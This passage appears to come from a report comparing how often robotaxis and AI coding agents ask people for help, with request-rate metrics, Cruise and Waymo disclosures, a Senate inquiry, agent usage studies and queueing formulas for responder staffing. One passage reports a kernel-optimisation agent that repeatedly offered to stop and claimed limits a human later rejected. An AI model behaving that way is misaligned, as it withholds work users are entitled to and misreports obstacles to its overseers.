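| 90% | 71% | 75% |
| Never | 46% | 63% |

Each column covers fewer than 25 combinations of model and task, so the dip at 50 per cent for missing goals is probably noise. Even a very late answer was generally better than none, which contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that an answer after the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than never asking. The clearest exception was missing inputs in the tasks with outside tools, where agents did worse with the latest answers than with none.

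A late answer can make an agent's work worse if the agent patches it instead of redoing it. In one office task, agents were told halfway through a budget report that all figures should be in thousands. Some rescaled the numbers they had already written and introduced rounding errors, so they scored lower than agents that were never told about the requirement.

The researchers also counted how many of the actions an agent took before each answer did not appear when it had full instructions. In the office tasks, the share of such actions rose from zero when the answer came 10 per cent of the way through to 22 per cent when it came at 90 per cent. These figures overstate the waste, because some of the extra actions were useful exploration. The zero is encouraging because it means an agent's first few steps, such as opening the right web page, are often the same whatever the answer is. In the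 shorter tasks with outside tools, however, the share was already 38 per cent at the earliest point.

This suggests that an agent should look around first, then ask before taking a step that later work will build on. Trinh and colleagues found that asking worked poorly when their agents had to write questions without seeing the database. Gulati and colleagues recommend that agents confirm the goal within their first few actions and ask about inputs in the first half of the task. Lin and colleagues note that a confidence estimate made at the last step comes too late to prevent an early mistake from spreading.

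The models that Gulati and colleagues tested rarely asked that early. In the 300 sessions where agents could ask questions, 72 per cent of first questions came between a quarter and half of the way through the task, even though the prompt included a warning that important information might be missing and an instruction to ask for it. Asking early would not have guaranteed success by itself. GPT-5.2 asked slightly earlier and much more often than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but completed 3 per cent of its sessions, compared with 11 per cent for Claude.

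The simulated user in those sessions was always available to reply, but real users are not always available. If an agent asks about the goal when it is 10 per cent of the way through a task and keeps working, it may be 60 per cent through by the time the user answers, and most of the benefit of asking may be lost. An agent that has asked about the goal should therefore pause or take only steps it can easily undo while it waits. It has more freedom to continue if it has asked which file to use.

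## How often driverless cars ask for help

No robotaxi company publishes a full count of how often its cars ask for help, which outsiders need to judge how much a fleet depends on people. The closest public figures come from Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors (GM), which released some during a crisis in 2023, and from a California regulator, whose data include Waymo's "remote assistance stops". The two sets count different things, so they can't be compared directly.

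### Ways to count requests

A company could describe the same day of driving in very different ways. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car drives 100 miles in eight hours and completes 12 trips. It sends ten requests for help and withdraws eight after five seconds each. A responder spends 30 seconds on each of the other two, approving the car's plan once and changing it once.

| Measure | Every request | Answered requests only |
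|---|---|---|
| Requests per mile | One every 10 miles | One every 50 miles |
| Requests per trip | 83 per 100 trips | 17 per 100 trips |
| Share of driving time with a request open | 0.35% | 0.21% |
| Share of requests that change the car's plan | 10% | 50% |

A car could ask for help every 10 miles but get it from a person only every 50 miles, with withdrawn requests accounting for the whole difference. A critic could accurately cite the first figure and the company the second.

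The number of requests per mile also depends on where the cars drive. If cars need help less often on motorways than on city streets, a company can lower its rate by adding motorway routes, even if its cars get no better at city driving. The number of requests per trip doesn't account for the distance driven, including the distance cars drive empty.

The share of driving time helps companies plan staffing, but it weights trivial and critical seconds equally. In the Austin school bus case, the responder answered with a single word, which would barely affect that share.

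People want to know whether the human made a difference, and the share of requests that change the car's plan seems to come closest to measuring that. But it misses the difference a person can make by approving a plan unchanged. A Motional car that stops and proposes a plan may get it approved every time, and it would then score zero even if it never moved without a person's consent.

A fifth measure, the number of vehicles per responder, needs figures for a whole fleet. It depends on whether the company counts parked cars and which workers it counts as responders. Cruise's figures show how much it matters who counts as a responder.

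### What Cruise disclosed in 2023

In November 2023 The New York Times reported that Cruise's workers intervened to assist its cars every 2.5 to five miles. The figure spread quickly, and its meaning changed slightly as others repeated it. Michigan Public's *Driverless car startup Cruise's no good, terrible year* (2023) described it as how often remote workers "had to intervene to control" the cars.

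Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, replied in the comments on Hacker News, a technology forum. He said the cars received remote assistance for an average of 2 to 4 per cent of the time in complicated city driving, according to Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles*. Teslarati's *Cruise CEO explains robotaxi fleet’s human remote assistance system* gives a fuller version of his reply, in which he explains that the newspaper's figure was how often cars started a session, and that the cars resolved many of those sessions before a human looked. He says many others were quick requests to confirm it was safe to proceed, and some took longer because a person had to guide the car through a tricky situation.

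Cruise then gave its own figure of one session every four to five miles. That is within the newspaper's range, although Teslarati treats it as a correction. The dispute was about what a session involved rather than how often one happened. A Cruise spokesperson said the advisors gave the cars information to help them find their way and did not control them.

Cruise's two figures are consistent with each other. At an assumed average of 10 mph, a car takes 24 to 30 minutes to drive four to five miles, and 2 to 4 per cent of that is roughly 30 to 70 seconds per session. Cruise also said it typically had one advisor for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. If each car was in a session 2 to 4 per cent of the time, an advisor would have been busy for 30 to 80 per cent of a shift, or less if the cars resolved many sessions alone.

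The New York Times had reported a very different staffing figure of 1.5 workers per vehicle, but that included all of Cruise's operations staff, not just the advisors who answered the cars' requests for help. The cars can seem barely autonomous or highly autonomous depending on whether someone cites this figure or the ratio of 15 to 20 cars per advisor.

Observers disagreed about whether the request rate was a problem. *Cruise Reports Lots Of Human Oversight Of Robotaxis, Is That Bad?* argued that the rate was not about safety and did not hurt the company's commercial prospects. Vogt wrote that lowering the rate much further would bring little cost benefit. Marcus was more critical in *Could Cruise be the Theranos of AI?*, suspecting that the cars would do badly if left alone, but conceded that Cruise might just be very careful and that many interventions might be minor. Marcus also noted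 that the public knew almost nothing about how any driverless car company used its remote staff.

Cruise had stopped its driverless service because of a crash by the time these figures came out. On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car ran her over, then dragged her 20 feet at 7 mph as it pulled to the kerb. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless operations later that month and said Cruise had withheld footage of the dragging. Cruise said it had provided the entire video from the start.

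Cruise then grounded nearly 1,000 vehicles nationwide. Vogt left in mid-November, and the company announced it would lay off nearly a quarter of its staff. In December 2024, GM (2024) said it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work, citing the time and resources it would need. GM said it would combine Cruise's engineers with its own to work on personal vehicles.

Cruise's cars asked for help every few miles, often before they were certain to need it, but in the crash one of them still drove with a person underneath it. A high request rate is therefore poor evidence that a car asks for help when it matters most.

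### The Senate inquiry of 2026

In letters dated 3 February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often their vehicles start remote assistance sessions, for example per vehicle-mile or per trip, and what proportion of sessions led to human input that changed the vehicle's driving plan. All seven declined to give either number, according to the first finding reported by his office.

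| Company | Response to the question about frequency |
|---|---|
| Aurora | The frequency "varies" |
| May Mobility | The rate changes continually, is not comparable between companies and is confidential |
| Motional | No rate, only the changing share of requests about unusual static obstacles |
| Nuro | No figure; such details could harm security or privacy, or reveal proprietary information |
| Tesla | Left the question out |
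| Waymo | The rate per mile has fallen, but the figures are trade secrets |
| Zoox | No figure; cars contact staff only when they need more input |

Tesla's letter reproduces Markey's questions one by one but omits 1(c). Near the end, Tesla says that answering certain other questions would reveal trade secrets. Interiano, for Aurora, adds only that the company has the procedures it needs to support its trucks.

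Waymo gave the longest answer. It keeps detailed records of request frequency by city and time of day, which it uses to plan staffing. McNamara writes that improvements to the automated driving system have "materially reduced" the number of requests per mile, and that Waymo expects the rate to keep falling. But McNamara doesn't say when the decline began, how large it was, or whether the rate includes withdrawn requests.

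That last omission matters because Waymo also says that its cars resolve a "vast majority" of requests before anyone answers. A company could then lower its reported rate by having its cars wait slightly longer before sending a request, since they would resolve some problems in the meantime. There is no evidence that Waymo did this. But outsiders can't tell whether Waymo has seen a fall in all requests or in answered requests, and the two would mean different things.

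When a car withdraws its request for help before a responder answers, that doesn't show the car was right. If it decided that a lane was open, for example, it may have had better evidence by then, or it may have made a mistake that the responder could have corrected. Telling these apart would require comparing the car's decisions with what responders would have said, and Waymo has published no such comparison.

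### Whether the companies should publish the rate

Markey's office argues that the public should know how often the cars rely on human guidance, because the companies make bold claims about safety and autonomy. It says frequent help from people would undermine the claims of autonomy, even if those people never steer. It also says lawmakers and regulators need the figure to understand the risks. The office is most concerned about Tesla, because its staff can drive a car remotely and because, in the office's view, it has misled customers before with names such as "Full Self-Driving".

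Waymo replies that the raw number of requests is "not material to understanding the performance of the ADS" (automated driving system). It says that the rate keeps falling, that the cars resolve most requests themselves, and that a car may ask even when it could confidently proceed. It also argues that publishing the figures would give competitors "deep insights" into its engineering progress and growth plans.

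These two arguments are hard to reconcile. If a competitor could learn about Waymo's engineering progress from the figures, the figures must reveal something about how well the system performs. Waymo could answer that only detailed records, broken down by city and hour, would help a competitor. That would be a good reason to withhold those records, but a weak reason to withhold a single national average. Markey had also asked for a rate, not the raw number that Waymo calls immaterial.

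May Mobility argues more convincingly that companies have no standard way of measuring requests, so the numbers aren't comparable and could mislead. The invented car above illustrates the problem, since its rate varied fivefold depending on the definition. But this is a reason for a regulator to set a definition, not for every company to keep its figures private.

Markey's office is right that a request rate shows how much a fleet depends on people, but it goes too far in treating the rate as a direct measure of danger. A car that asks about every odd cone may be safer than one that guesses, and Cruise's record shows that a car can ask often and still fail badly. A regulator interested in safety would learn more from the share of wrong answers and from cases where a car should have asked but didn't. The regulator would still need the request rate to put those numbers in proportion, because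 100 wrong answers a year would be 10% of 1,000 requests but only 0.001% of ten million.

### What Waymo's staffing allows

Waymo has kept its rate private, but its staffing figures set a limit on it. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 responders on duty at any given time, and its cars drove over four million miles a week. Responders can't answer more requests than they have time for, so:

> most answered requests per mile = (responders × seconds in a week × share of time busy) / (seconds per request × miles in a week)

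A week has 604,800 seconds, so 70 responders supply about 42 million seconds of work. Spread over four million miles, that is about 10.6 seconds per mile.

Nobody can answer requests every second of a shift, so this estimate assumes that responders are busy half the time, which leaves 5.3 seconds of answering time per mile. If each request takes 30 seconds, the cars could have received at most about one answer every 5.7 miles, or up to 1.8 answers per ride at 400,000 rides a week.

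Both assumptions matter a great deal. The table shows the shortest average distance between answered requests under different values.

| Seconds per request | Busy 25% of the time | Busy 50% | Busy 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.8 miles | 1.9 miles | 1.2 miles |
| 30 | 11.3 miles | 5.7 miles | 3.5 miles |
| 60 | 22.7 miles | 11.3 miles | 7.1 miles |

Waymo has not disclosed its average handling time or how busy its responders are. It says an interaction typically lasts "only seconds", which could mean five or 50. The 30-second figure is at the low end of the range implied by Cruise's numbers, but Cruise was a different company with older software.

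This calculation gives the highest rate of requests the staff could handle under the stated assumptions, not an estimate of the actual rate. Waymo has to cover busy evenings, failures at one of its centres and sudden bursts of requests, so it may need 70 people even if the average workload is much smaller than they could handle. Many responders may be idle at quiet times.

Two details make the true limit somewhat lower. The 70 responders include the US team that deals with collisions and the police, so not all of their time goes to ordinary questions. The cars also drove more than four million miles, so the staff had slightly less time per mile.

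The ceiling applies only to requests that staff open, because a request withdrawn before then takes up no staff time. If the cars withdrew nine out of ten requests before anyone opened them, they could send one about every 0.6 miles without exceeding the ceiling. The staffing figures alone therefore don't rule out that Waymo's cars ask for help as often as Cruise's did.

### What California's data add

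Newer data from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services in the state, include 161,824 remote assistance stops by Waymo cars from July to September 2026, according to Hubbard. He describes these as stops where the company's remote team helps a car. They happened 4.9 times per 1,000 miles, or about once every 200 miles, and about four times per 100 rides.

Waymo's figure of one stop every 200 miles is the best recent one for any robotaxi company, but it isn't a full request rate. A count of stops would leave out questions that a car asks while it keeps driving, and perhaps those it withdraws before a person helps. The figure also isn't directly comparable to Cruise's one session every four to five miles, which included sessions that no human looked at.

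Stops per mile were the same as in the previous quarter, but Hubbard's figures imply that stops per 100 rides rose from about 3.3 to about 4, because Waymo's cars drove 18 per cent more miles and gave 3 per cent fewer rides. The cars had mostly driven further without passengers, though a reader who saw only the figure per ride might think they had become worse at driving. Hubbard concludes that remote help grows with miles, not rides, but two quarters are little evidence for a general rule.

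The flat rate doesn't contradict Waymo's claim of a long-term decline, because Waymo made that claim in February about an earlier period and about requests rather than stops. But the rate also doesn't show the continued improvement Waymo said it expected. Driving conditions changed between the two quarters too, as Waymo had paused its freeway service for more than two months and began bringing it back at the end of July. If freeway miles produce fewer stops, the rate on city streets may have risen slightly, but the published figures don't separate freeway and city driving.

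The staffing ceiling is also far above the rate of stops in California's count. If each request takes 30 seconds and responders spend half their time answering, the ceiling is about 176 answered requests per 1,000 miles, or 36 times the rate of stops. The stops averaged about 73 an hour across the state, which would be roughly one an hour for each of the 70 responders Waymo had on duty in February. Even if each stop took a responder five minutes, the stops would use only about 9 per cent of the responders' time.

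This comparison is rough because it mixes worldwide staffing from February with California data from the summer, but the difference in dates probably doesn't explain such a wide gap. Responders may spend most of their time on work that doesn't involve a stop, such as checking cabins or answering requests from moving cars. Or Waymo may keep many more people on duty than an average hour requires, so that someone is free when unusually many cars need help at once.

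## How often AI agents ask, and how the rate changes with autonomy

AI developers have published more than robotaxi companies about how often people step in, though most of the detail is about one product, Claude Code. Claude Code seems to ask more questions on harder work, but two counts of how often it asks differ widely. Even an accurate rate wouldn't show whether agents will need more or less human time in future, because the work people give them is also changing.

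### What Anthropic measured

For its February 2026 study, Anthropic divided Claude Code sessions into turns. A turn begins when Claude starts work and ends when Claude finishes, asks a question, or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than about 25 minutes in late September 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026.

Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 sessions by the complexity of the user's goal. On the most complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest. Users also interrupted Claude more often on complex tasks, but the increase was smaller.

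Anthropic's text gives no exact rates. *What Anthropic's Agent Autonomy Research Means for Your Content Operations* (2026), a summary by the software vendor Cosmic, reports that on the most complex tasks Claude asked questions on 16.4 per cent of turns and users interrupted it on 7.1 per cent. Cosmic probably took both numbers from Anthropic's chart. If they are right, Claude asked 2.3 times as often as users interrupted on these tasks, and it asked on fewer than 8.2 per cent of turns on the simplest ones.

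The reasons Anthropic recorded for Claude's stops also suggest who could answer. In about 48 per cent of stops, Claude was offering a choice of approaches or clearing up a vague request, so the answer depends on what the user wants. Another 23 per cent were for passwords, access or approval, which someone with authority has to give. Only the 21 per cent that sought test results or diagnostic information look like questions a hired responder might answer without special powers.

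Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent of interruptions). Some of these may have come at points where Claude should have asked. Another 17 per cent came because Claude was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much.

Experienced Claude users answered fewer permission requests than new users but stepped in more often on their own initiative. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved every action automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among people with 750 sessions. Interruptions rose from 5 per cent of turns among new users to about 9 per cent among experienced ones.

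The main evidence of change over time comes from Anthropic's own staff. From August to December 2025, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. This does not show that Claude asked less on the same work, because an intervention is not necessarily an answer to a question and Anthropic did not give staff the same tasks in both months.

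### Doubts about the study

In a study of Claude, Claude itself classified the sessions, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's researchers from checking the classifications against the conversations by hand. Anthropic later acknowledged, in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, that results from the tool it uses for such studies are sensitive to how researchers word a question, and that the resulting errors are hard to catch. According to the *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), Claude also makes a judgement whenever a question demands one, even if the conversation gives it little evidence. Some of the recorded reasons for stopping could therefore be plausible guesses.

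Anthropic takes the rise in questions on complex tasks as a sign that Claude has some awareness of its own uncertainty. A simpler possible explanation is that turns on complex tasks probably contain more actions, each of which is another chance to run into something worth asking about. If every action had a 1 per cent chance of leading to a question, 9.6 per cent of 10-action turns would end in a question, compared with 18.2 per cent of 20-action turns. Claude would ask almost twice as often on the longer turns without being any more cautious. Anthropic could test this by publishing questions per action as well as per turn.

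The study also can't show whether Claude asked at the right moments. Anthropic warns that Claude may not have, that some questions may have been unnecessary, and that product features such as Plan Mode may have affected the result. The *CONTRA* paper gives the example of an agent asking something its instructions already answer, and such a question raises the rate without helping anyone.

*Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) gives a small example from a project in which an agent tried to make programs called kernels run faster. The agent asked the human 35 structured questions, and 24 of them offered the option of accepting the current result or stopping. It seems to have been asking for permission to stop when it needed a reason to continue. Every large improvement followed a question from the human that sent the agent to a different part of the system or rejected a limit it had claimed, and none followed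 a message that supplied missing information.

More opportunities to ask don't necessarily help. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), a test in which agents build new software for a client with incomplete requirements, two models did better when they had to finish asking before they began coding. One model passed 30 tasks under this rule that it failed when it could keep asking during the work, while the reverse happened on seven tasks. For the other model, the numbers were 29 and three.

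### A much lower count

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) offers an outside check on Anthropic's results. It collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had chosen to publish their logs, and about 69 per cent of the data came from Claude Code. Its results for Claude Code differ sharply from Anthropic's.

| | Anthropic's study | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|
| Median turn | About 45 seconds | About 20 seconds |
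| Turns in which Claude asks for clarification | 16.4% on the most complex tasks | 3.0–3.2%, depending on who writes the code |
| Turns in which users interrupt | 7.1% on the most complex tasks | 3.5–5.2%, depending on who writes the code |

Anthropic found that Claude asks more often than users interrupt on complex tasks, while SWE-chat found the opposite on average over all tasks. This difference in tasks may explain part of the gap. The developers who share their logs are also early adopters, who may give clearer instructions than most users. The two studies may also count questions differently, since "Shall I continue?" at the end of a message could be a request for clarification or just politeness. The published rates are not enough to choose between these explanations.

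SWE-chat also gives some evidence about autonomy, measured by how much of the committed code the agent wrote. The share of sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99 per cent of it rose from under 20 per cent in February 2026 to over 50 per cent in recent months. Yet Claude asked for clarification at almost the same rate per turn whether it wrote nearly all of the code, some of it or none.

However, the developers corrected Claude's output, rejected it or reported a failure in about 46 per cent of turns, or about 15 times for every question Claude asked. Counting help requests therefore leaves out most of the human effort in these sessions. It would capture more of the work in a robotaxi operation, where responders wait for a car to contact them instead of watching it drive.

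GitHub's Copilot cloud agent shows why an absence of human input can mislead. It works alone on a reported problem, then submits a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes for developers to review. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,581 pull requests and found that nobody sent the agent back to do more work on 58 per cent of them. Developers never accepted 38 per cent of that group, and they often added their own changes to the ones they did accept. Only about 22 per cent of all the pull requests went into the software with no further instruction or code from a person.

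Developers accepted 78 per cent of the pull requests they commented on and 62 per cent of the rest. The comments may have improved the work, or developers may have commented only on work worth saving. Either way, when a developer abandons a bad result without commenting, the intervention rate falls just as it would if the agent had made no mistakes.

### Three changes happening together

More autonomy doesn't predictably raise or lower requests for help. A better agent may need less help with a given task, but its users then give it harder and longer tasks and run more copies of it.

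There is little direct evidence for the first of these changes. A more capable agent should ask less about things it can work out for itself, such as why a test is failing. But even a very capable agent can't work out a preference that nobody recorded, and it may notice more of the gaps in its instructions. Edwards and Schuster's system, for example, did better than an agent that couldn't ask. Gemini 3 Flash asked no questions in Gulati and colleagues' sessions, but that hardly shows that it needed less help.

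A proper test would give successive models the same incomplete tasks in the same product, then compare the questions they ask and their results. The product must stay the same because it can also affect how often an agent stops. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions under auto mode than under the previous default, and that difference comes from how the product handles permissions.

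There is better evidence that people are handing over longer tasks. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) had a model estimate how long each request to OpenAI's Codex would take an experienced person. The share of individual users who sent at least one request estimated to take a person at least an hour rose from 35.4 per cent in December 2025 to 70.2 per cent by May 2026. For requests of at least eight hours, the share rose from 2.1 to 25.6 per cent.

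These are shares of users, not of tasks. Someone who uses Codex more often is more likely to send at least one long request, so part of the rise may come from heavier use. The durations are also estimates from a small sample of users who let OpenAI train on their data. Still, an increase this large in five months probably reflects a real change in what people ask for.

The number of agents is growing too. Weekly active users of Codex increased more than fivefold between January and June 2026. Most people outside OpenAI still used one agent at a time, but 28.6 per cent of OpenAI's own users had five or more running simultaneously at some point in a single week. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the driverless-vehicle company Nuro, told Vorwerck that he usually has three or four Claude Code sessions open, and that one agent worked from 10 p.m. until 5 a.m.

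The Codex study measures how much work people delegate, how long agents run and how many run together, but not how often Codex asks for help. Johnston and colleagues excluded gaps of more than 30 minutes from running time. Agents were often waiting for their users during these gaps, so the gaps could have shown how long agents wait.

### Calculating the human load

The three changes fit into one formula for the time people spend answering requests:

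> human load = machines × work per machine × request rate × handling time

The request rate has to use the same unit as the work, such as requests per mile for driving or requests per task for an AI agent.

Suppose a company runs 10 agents that each complete 20 tasks a day and ask one question per task. Each answer takes two minutes, so employees spend 400 minutes a day answering. A better model then halves the number of questions per task, and the company responds by tripling the number of agents.

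| | Before | After | After, if answers take longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Tasks per agent per day | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Questions per task | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Minutes per question | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Human minutes per day | 400 | 600 | 900 |

The load rises by half even though each task needs half as many questions. It would stay level only if the number of questions per task fell by two-thirds. If the remaining questions also took three minutes each, the load would more than double. The developer could truthfully advertise that the agent asks half as often, even though the customer would need more people to answer its questions.

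All the numbers in this example are invented. Of the four factors, growth in the number of agents and in the size of their tasks has the best evidence. The trend in the request rate is uncertain, and neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's usage study reports how long people take to answer a typical question.

For agents, the formula needs a second term for time spent on corrections the agent didn't request. Suppose that in 100 turns an agent asks three questions that take a minute each, and the user makes 46 corrections that take two minutes each. The total is 95 minutes. If the agent asked 20 more questions and they prevented 15 of the corrections, the total would fall to 85 minutes. A higher request rate can therefore save human time if the questions prevent enough corrections. The frequency of corrections comes from SWE-chat, but the times and the benefit of the extra questions are assumptions.

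### A mile and a task

The formula is fairly simple to apply to a robotaxi fleet because a mile stays roughly the same unit from year to year. A company can account for route changes by comparing the same roads at the same times of day. Waymo's claimed fall in requests per mile would therefore be easy to interpret if the company said which requests it counts.

Waymo plans to expand its fleet fivefold by the end of 2027. Under the formula, if each car covers the same distance and each answered request takes as long as before, answered requests per mile would have to fall by 80 per cent to keep the total load unchanged.

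An agent's task can be as small as renaming a variable or as large as building an application, and the mix of tasks can change within months. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Over that period, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 per cent, while the share spent on writing and data analysis grew from about 10 to 20 per cent. The estimated value of the average session, based on what freelancers would charge, rose by 27 per cent.

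A rate per turn is still hard to interpret because it mixes large assignments with small follow-up requests. In a typical session, Claude took about five actions per prompt from a novice and about 12 per prompt from an expert. In Codex conversations, the first turn was more than twice as likely as the fourth to request work that would take a person over an hour.

Suppose that in January an agent does ten one-hour tasks a day and asks one question on each. In June it does two eight-hour tasks a day and asks three questions on each.

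| Measure | January | June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions per task | 1 | 3 | 200% more |
| Questions per hour of human-equivalent work | 1 | 0.375 | 63% fewer |
| Questions per day | 10 | 6 | 40% fewer |

Depending on the unit of measurement, the same agent could correctly be described as needing three times as much help as before or less than half as much. Hours of human-equivalent work are probably the closest equivalent to a robotaxi's miles, but someone has to estimate them, and an eight-hour task can be dull and clearly specified while a one-hour task is full of hard choices. The total minutes people spend on questions and corrections is the most useful figure for planning staffing, but a fixed set of test tasks is better for judging whether the agent has improved.

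### The requests that remain

As machines learn to handle the simplest problems, the requests that still reach people will probably be harder on average. Suppose a fleet of robotaxis or agents sends 100 requests a day, of which 80 take 10 seconds to answer and 20 take a minute, for a total of 2,000 seconds. If the machines learn to handle the 80 easy ones, the number of requests falls by 80 per cent, but the time people spend answering falls by only 40 per cent, because the 20 hard ones still take 1,200 seconds. The average handling time triples, from 20 seconds to 60, even though nobody is working more slowly.

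The answers may also become less reliable. If people get 1 per cent of the easy requests wrong and 10 per cent of the hard ones, their overall error rate is 2.8 per cent at first and 10 per cent once the easy requests are gone. They make fewer mistakes in total, but each answer is more likely to be wrong. Under the threshold formula with a fallible responder, the lower chance of a right answer and the extra time it takes both mean the machine should ask less readily. A threshold based on the old mix of requests would therefore make the machine ask too often.

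Measurements support only parts of this argument. Motional's figures show that the mix of requests can change a great deal, but not that the other requests take longer or that staff get more of them wrong. In Shaikh's test, the larger model did worse than usual on the problems the smaller one had failed. That supports the idea that leftover cases are harder, though the responder was software.

It's also possible that the remaining requests will be easy for the right person. An agent that can solve every technical problem may still have to ask whether a user prefers blue or green, which the user can answer in a second but a stranger would find hard. A robotaxi's remaining requests are more likely to be hard for everyone, because they come from scenes that are confusing to look at.

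Lack of practice could make the problem worse. If 300 responders share 100 questions a year about flooded roads, and the questions arrive at random, about 72 per cent of the responders will get none that year. A company could send all of these questions to a small specialist team, as Waymo does with collisions and the police, or have everyone rehearse on recorded examples. Users of coding agents rarely have either option. Someone whose agent writes nearly all the code may gradually lose track of how it works, and then get a question about the part they understand least. None of the studies here measures whether this happens.

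Some evidence suggests that the responder's knowledge matters most when work goes wrong. Among sessions that ran into trouble, Anthropic found clear evidence of eventual success in 4 per cent of novices' sessions and 15 per cent of experts' sessions, after adjusting for the type and value of the work. Novices gave up without any code in 19 per cent of their troubled sessions, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for everyone else. Claude judged users' expertise from the same transcripts, so a session that went well may have made its user look more expert.

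Fewer easy requests could also make people more careful. In Anthropic's approval experiment, testers caught fewer dangerous commands as they worked through more prompts. Most real prompts are probably harmless, so removing those might leave people with more attention for the rest. But people might also have so little to do that they are slow to notice new requests, and they would have less recent experience judging them. The experiment didn't test how well people judge rare requests, so it can't show which effect is larger.

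## How many people are needed to answer

Multiplying the number of requests by the average handling time gives the total human work, but doesn't show how long each machine waits. Requests arrive at irregular times, and some arrive while every responder is busy. The wait depends heavily on how many people share the work, which favours robotaxi companies. Any trained responder can usually take a car's next request, while many of an agent's questions can go only to its user.

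### Why waits grow so steeply

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, starts from the arrival rate (such as requests per hour), the handling time and the number of responders. Together these give the utilisation, which is the share of their time that responders are busy:

> utilisation = arrival rate × handling time / number of responders

Suppose one responder gets 96 requests an hour, and each takes 30 seconds on average. The responder is busy for 48 minutes of the hour, or 80 per cent of the time, yet the average request waits 120 seconds before the responder looks at it. If requests came exactly every 37.5 seconds and each took exactly 30, none would wait. In practice three may arrive in one minute and none in the next two, and the responder can't use idle time to answer requests that haven't arrived yet.

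For N responders with utilisation u and an average handling time of s:

> mean wait = P × s / (N × (1 − u))

Here P is the chance that a request finds everyone busy. With one responder, P is the same as u, so the mean wait is 0.8 × 30 / 0.2, or 120 seconds. With more responders, P comes from the Erlang C formula, named after an engineer who studied telephone exchanges. If A = N × u:

> T = A^N / (N! × (1 − u))
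>
> P = T / (1 + A + A²/2! + … + A^(N−1)/(N−1)! + T)

For a pool of ten at 80 per cent utilisation, P is 41 per cent and the mean wait is about 6 seconds. Each of the ten does as much work as the lone responder. The wait is shorter because a request waits only when all ten are busy, and then one becomes free about every three seconds.

The table gives the mean wait for requests that take 30 seconds on average. The last column is for a pool of 70, the number of responders Waymo had on duty in February.

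| Utilisation | One responder | Pool of 10 | Pool of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 seconds | 0.2 seconds | Almost none |
| 80% | 120 seconds | 6 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| 90% | 270 seconds | 20 seconds | 1 second |
| 95% | 570 seconds | 50 seconds | 5 seconds |

A large pool can therefore be very busy and still answer quickly. Waymo's average response time of "a matter of seconds" would be possible at any of these utilisation levels, so it doesn't show how much spare capacity the company has.

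Dividing a pool into specialist teams, as Waymo partly does, loses some of the benefit of pooling. If a company split a pool of ten people into two teams of five, each at 80 per cent utilisation, the mean wait would rise from 6 seconds to 17. Specialists may give better answers, but the company needs more people to answer as fast as a single pool would.

These figures assume that handling times vary a lot and that no machine withdraws its request. If every answer took exactly 30 seconds, the lone responder's queue would be half as long. The formula also assumes that requests arrive independently, so it greatly underestimates waits when one event makes many machines ask at once.

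### When only one person can answer

When an AI agent asks what its user wants, often only that user can answer, so hiring more people would not shorten the wait.

Agents usually wait for answers because the user is doing something else. High utilisation is rarely the main problem, since few users would spend 48 minutes of every hour answering agents. If a user checks on their agents once an hour, a question waits half an hour on average, even if the answer takes ten seconds. Robotaxi responders don't add this delay because they are already at their desks.

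Wang and colleagues modeled this situation mathematically. Several agents share one person, and each agent has a single task with one missing requirement. Time passes in periods, each long enough for one search of the records or one step of work that doesn't depend on the missing requirement. In each period, the person is available with a fixed probability and can answer at most one question. An agent can keep working or searching after it asks, and it withdraws the question if a search succeeds.

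A central controller decides what every agent does and which question the person answers. It tries to minimise a weighted total of delay, searches, interruptions from new questions and the time the person spends on each answer. Delay counts for more when a task is urgent.

Giving an agent other work can make it better to ask sooner. In one example, the person is available half the time and the records have an even chance of containing the answer. An agent with nothing else to do should search first and ask only if that fails, so the person has to answer half the time. An agent with one step of work left should ask immediately and do the work if the person is available, because searching would use up time it needs for the work and waiting for a person would not. This raises the chance of a human answer to 75 per cent.

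Letting agents withdraw questions can also increase the number that people answer, because an agent can ask early and keep searching. In the same example, the option lowers the total cost only slightly, from 3.60 to 3.55, but raises the chance of a human answer from 50 to 75 per cent. An agent that asks often may therefore be using its user's attention well. Claude Code pauses when it asks a clarification question, so it can't fully benefit from either effect within one session.

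### Why each agent can't set its own priority

Wang and colleagues prove that no score based only on a question's own urgency and difficulty can always identify the best question for a shared person to answer next, because the best choice depends on which other questions are waiting.

An example with three tasks shows this. Task A is four times as urgent as task B, and task C is half as urgent as B. The records have a 75 per cent chance of containing the answer to A and a 10 per cent chance of containing the answer to B. Only the person can answer C. The table gives the expected total cost of each choice when the person is always available.

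| Questions waiting | Answer A first | Answer B first | Answer C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 | Not applicable |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 | 7.860 |

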